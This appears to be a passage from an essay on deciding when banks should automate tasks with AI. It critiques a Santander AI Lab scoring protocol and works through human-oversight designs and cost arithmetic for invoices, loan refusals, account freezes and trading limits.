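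In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) of Santander's AI Lab go furthest and calculate a score. To be automated, a job has to pass five gates in turn. If automation would bring a net benefit of less than 15%, the job stays with a person. Each of four risks (loss of know-how, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and loss of trust) must then score below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. A job that passes every gate must also have a weighted average below 0.60. These settings are not the bank's official policy.

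A person may do the job, decide with help from AI, or supervise AI that does the work, depending on which gate the job fails. Entering invoice data has a weighted average of 0.10, so the firm can automate it. Approving loans in the UK scores 0.85 on regulation, so AI would do it under supervision.

The protocol's strengths are that a firm uses it to decide whether to automate before committing itself, and that anyone with the same inputs can reproduce the result. But the weights come from discussions inside the lab. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say they have not tested the weights against outcomes, and that a study of past automation decisions has no results yet. They show that the results for their four main examples would not change if the thresholds rose by 14%.

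The inputs can matter more than the thresholds. The regulatory score is

0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × cost of reversal

For the UK loan the three parts are 1.00, 0.91 and 0.40, which gives 0.85. The jurisdiction figure is based on answering "yes" to whether regulation requires a person in the loop. UK law now gives refused applicants a review afterwards but generally doesn't require a person to make the decision. If the bank changes that answer to "no", the jurisdiction figure falls to 0.51 and the total to 0.68. The loan then passes the gate, although it matters just as much to the baker.

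One part of the resilience score seems to be reversed, because a job scores as less risky to automate if the person doing it detects new kinds of threat. Other things equal, a fraud analyst who spots new scams gets a score about 0.17 lower than one who never does, so the firm would find it easier to replace the better analyst. This seems to conflict with Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' own argument that people are valuable because AI systems tend to fail together in unfamiliar conditions.

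The protocol also includes a useful warning for when a firm has automated 80% of the working time in a whole process, because automating five steps that are each safe to automate can together leave nobody able to make a loan by hand. However, the warning does not apply if regulation requires a person at any one step, even if that person has only 15 seconds to review each case.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues concede that a firm could adjust the settings to "ratify cost-driven outcomes under procedural cover". The ordered questions have the same weakness, since somebody has to decide what counts as serious damage. But a bank that writes "could cost somebody a business" has to defend those words, which is harder than defending a number such as 0.68.

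### Four decisions

The questions give different answers for four common tasks.

| Task | What settles it | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | Most errors are small, familiar and reversible | A random sample, with approval of the largest |
| Refusing a small-business loan | The applicant could lose her business | A person approves each refusal |
| Freezing an account | Money may leave within seconds, but a long freeze can ruin a firm | Software freezes, and a person confirms within hours |
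| Changing a fund's trading limits | The limit is a choice about how much loss to accept | No automation |

Suppose the software matches 1% of invoices wrongly and each error costs £80 to correct. A perfect reviewer would save an average of £0.80 per invoice, but each review would cost £6. If the reviewer has the same catch rate and wrongful override rate as before, and a wrongful override costs £20 in delays, review saves money only when an error would cost more than about £1,600. For other invoices, checking a monthly sample of 50 is probably enough. If a new fault causes wrong matches on 5% of invoices, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one wrong match in the first month.

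In the loan example, whether a review is worthwhile depends on whose losses the bank counts. Suppose one refusal in ten is wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the bank £400 in expected profit. An officer who catches 40% of them earns the bank an average of £16 per refusal reviewed, but each review costs £185. If a wrong refusal also costs the applicant £6,000 because her old oven keeps failing, the average benefit rises to £256. The total cost is about £199, including £14 for the occasional loan that the officer should not have made. The benefit then exceeds the cost, but most of it goes to the applicant while the bank pays for the review.

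This decision falls under livelihood in the table, so the bank can justify the review without the £6,000 figure. For loans that the software would approve, the bank can use the cost test instead.

A freeze is harder because the harm grows with time. A one-hour freeze hardly affects an honest bakery, but a freeze from Wednesday to Monday means nobody gets paid. The software should therefore act at once, and an investigator should confirm or lift the freeze the same day. If nobody has looked at it after four hours, the software should alert a manager. Thirty freezes a day at 12 minutes each would take six hours, which one investigator can manage. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest human-on-the-loop oversight for fraud detection, which suits the first minutes of a freeze but not a freeze that has lasted for days.

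The bank also needs a limit on automatic freezes in case the software goes wrong. It might halt them after 100 in an hour and alert staff, who can raise the limit if criminals really have attacked 500 accounts.

Trading limits change perhaps a dozen times a year, so there are few past cases to test software on. More importantly, a limit sets how much the fund can lose before somebody intervenes, and its managers must answer to investors for that. Software can calculate how each proposed limit would have performed in past markets. A manager should then propose the change, and a risk officer who does not share in the trading profits should approve it. Two hours of their time costs little compared with the $48 million that Citigroup lost in London.

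The fund can make one exception by letting a program tighten a limit immediately, within a range that people have approved. Only people may loosen a limit, and any increase should expire on a fixed date, unlike the increase that Citigroup's staff made to a threshold during the pandemic.

### When to ask again

The Financial Stability Board expects firms to reassess risks periodically and after events such as an incident or a drop in performance. Its draft also suggests triggers for switching between forms of oversight. For the invoices, the trigger could be three or more errors in a monthly sample of 50. If the software were still wrong only 1% of the time, chance alone would set off the trigger about once in 70 months. The firm could then have staff approve every match until they find the cause.

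An institution should also review which decisions need a person when it gives an agent a new tool or adopts a better model. A new tool may make a previously reversible action impossible to undo.

The person who answers the questions should not benefit from the answers. A head of operations with a savings target can make almost any review look wasteful by entering a lower figure for L, the cost of an uncaught error. The risk team should set that figure, write down where it came from and compare it each year with the actual cost of uncaught errors.
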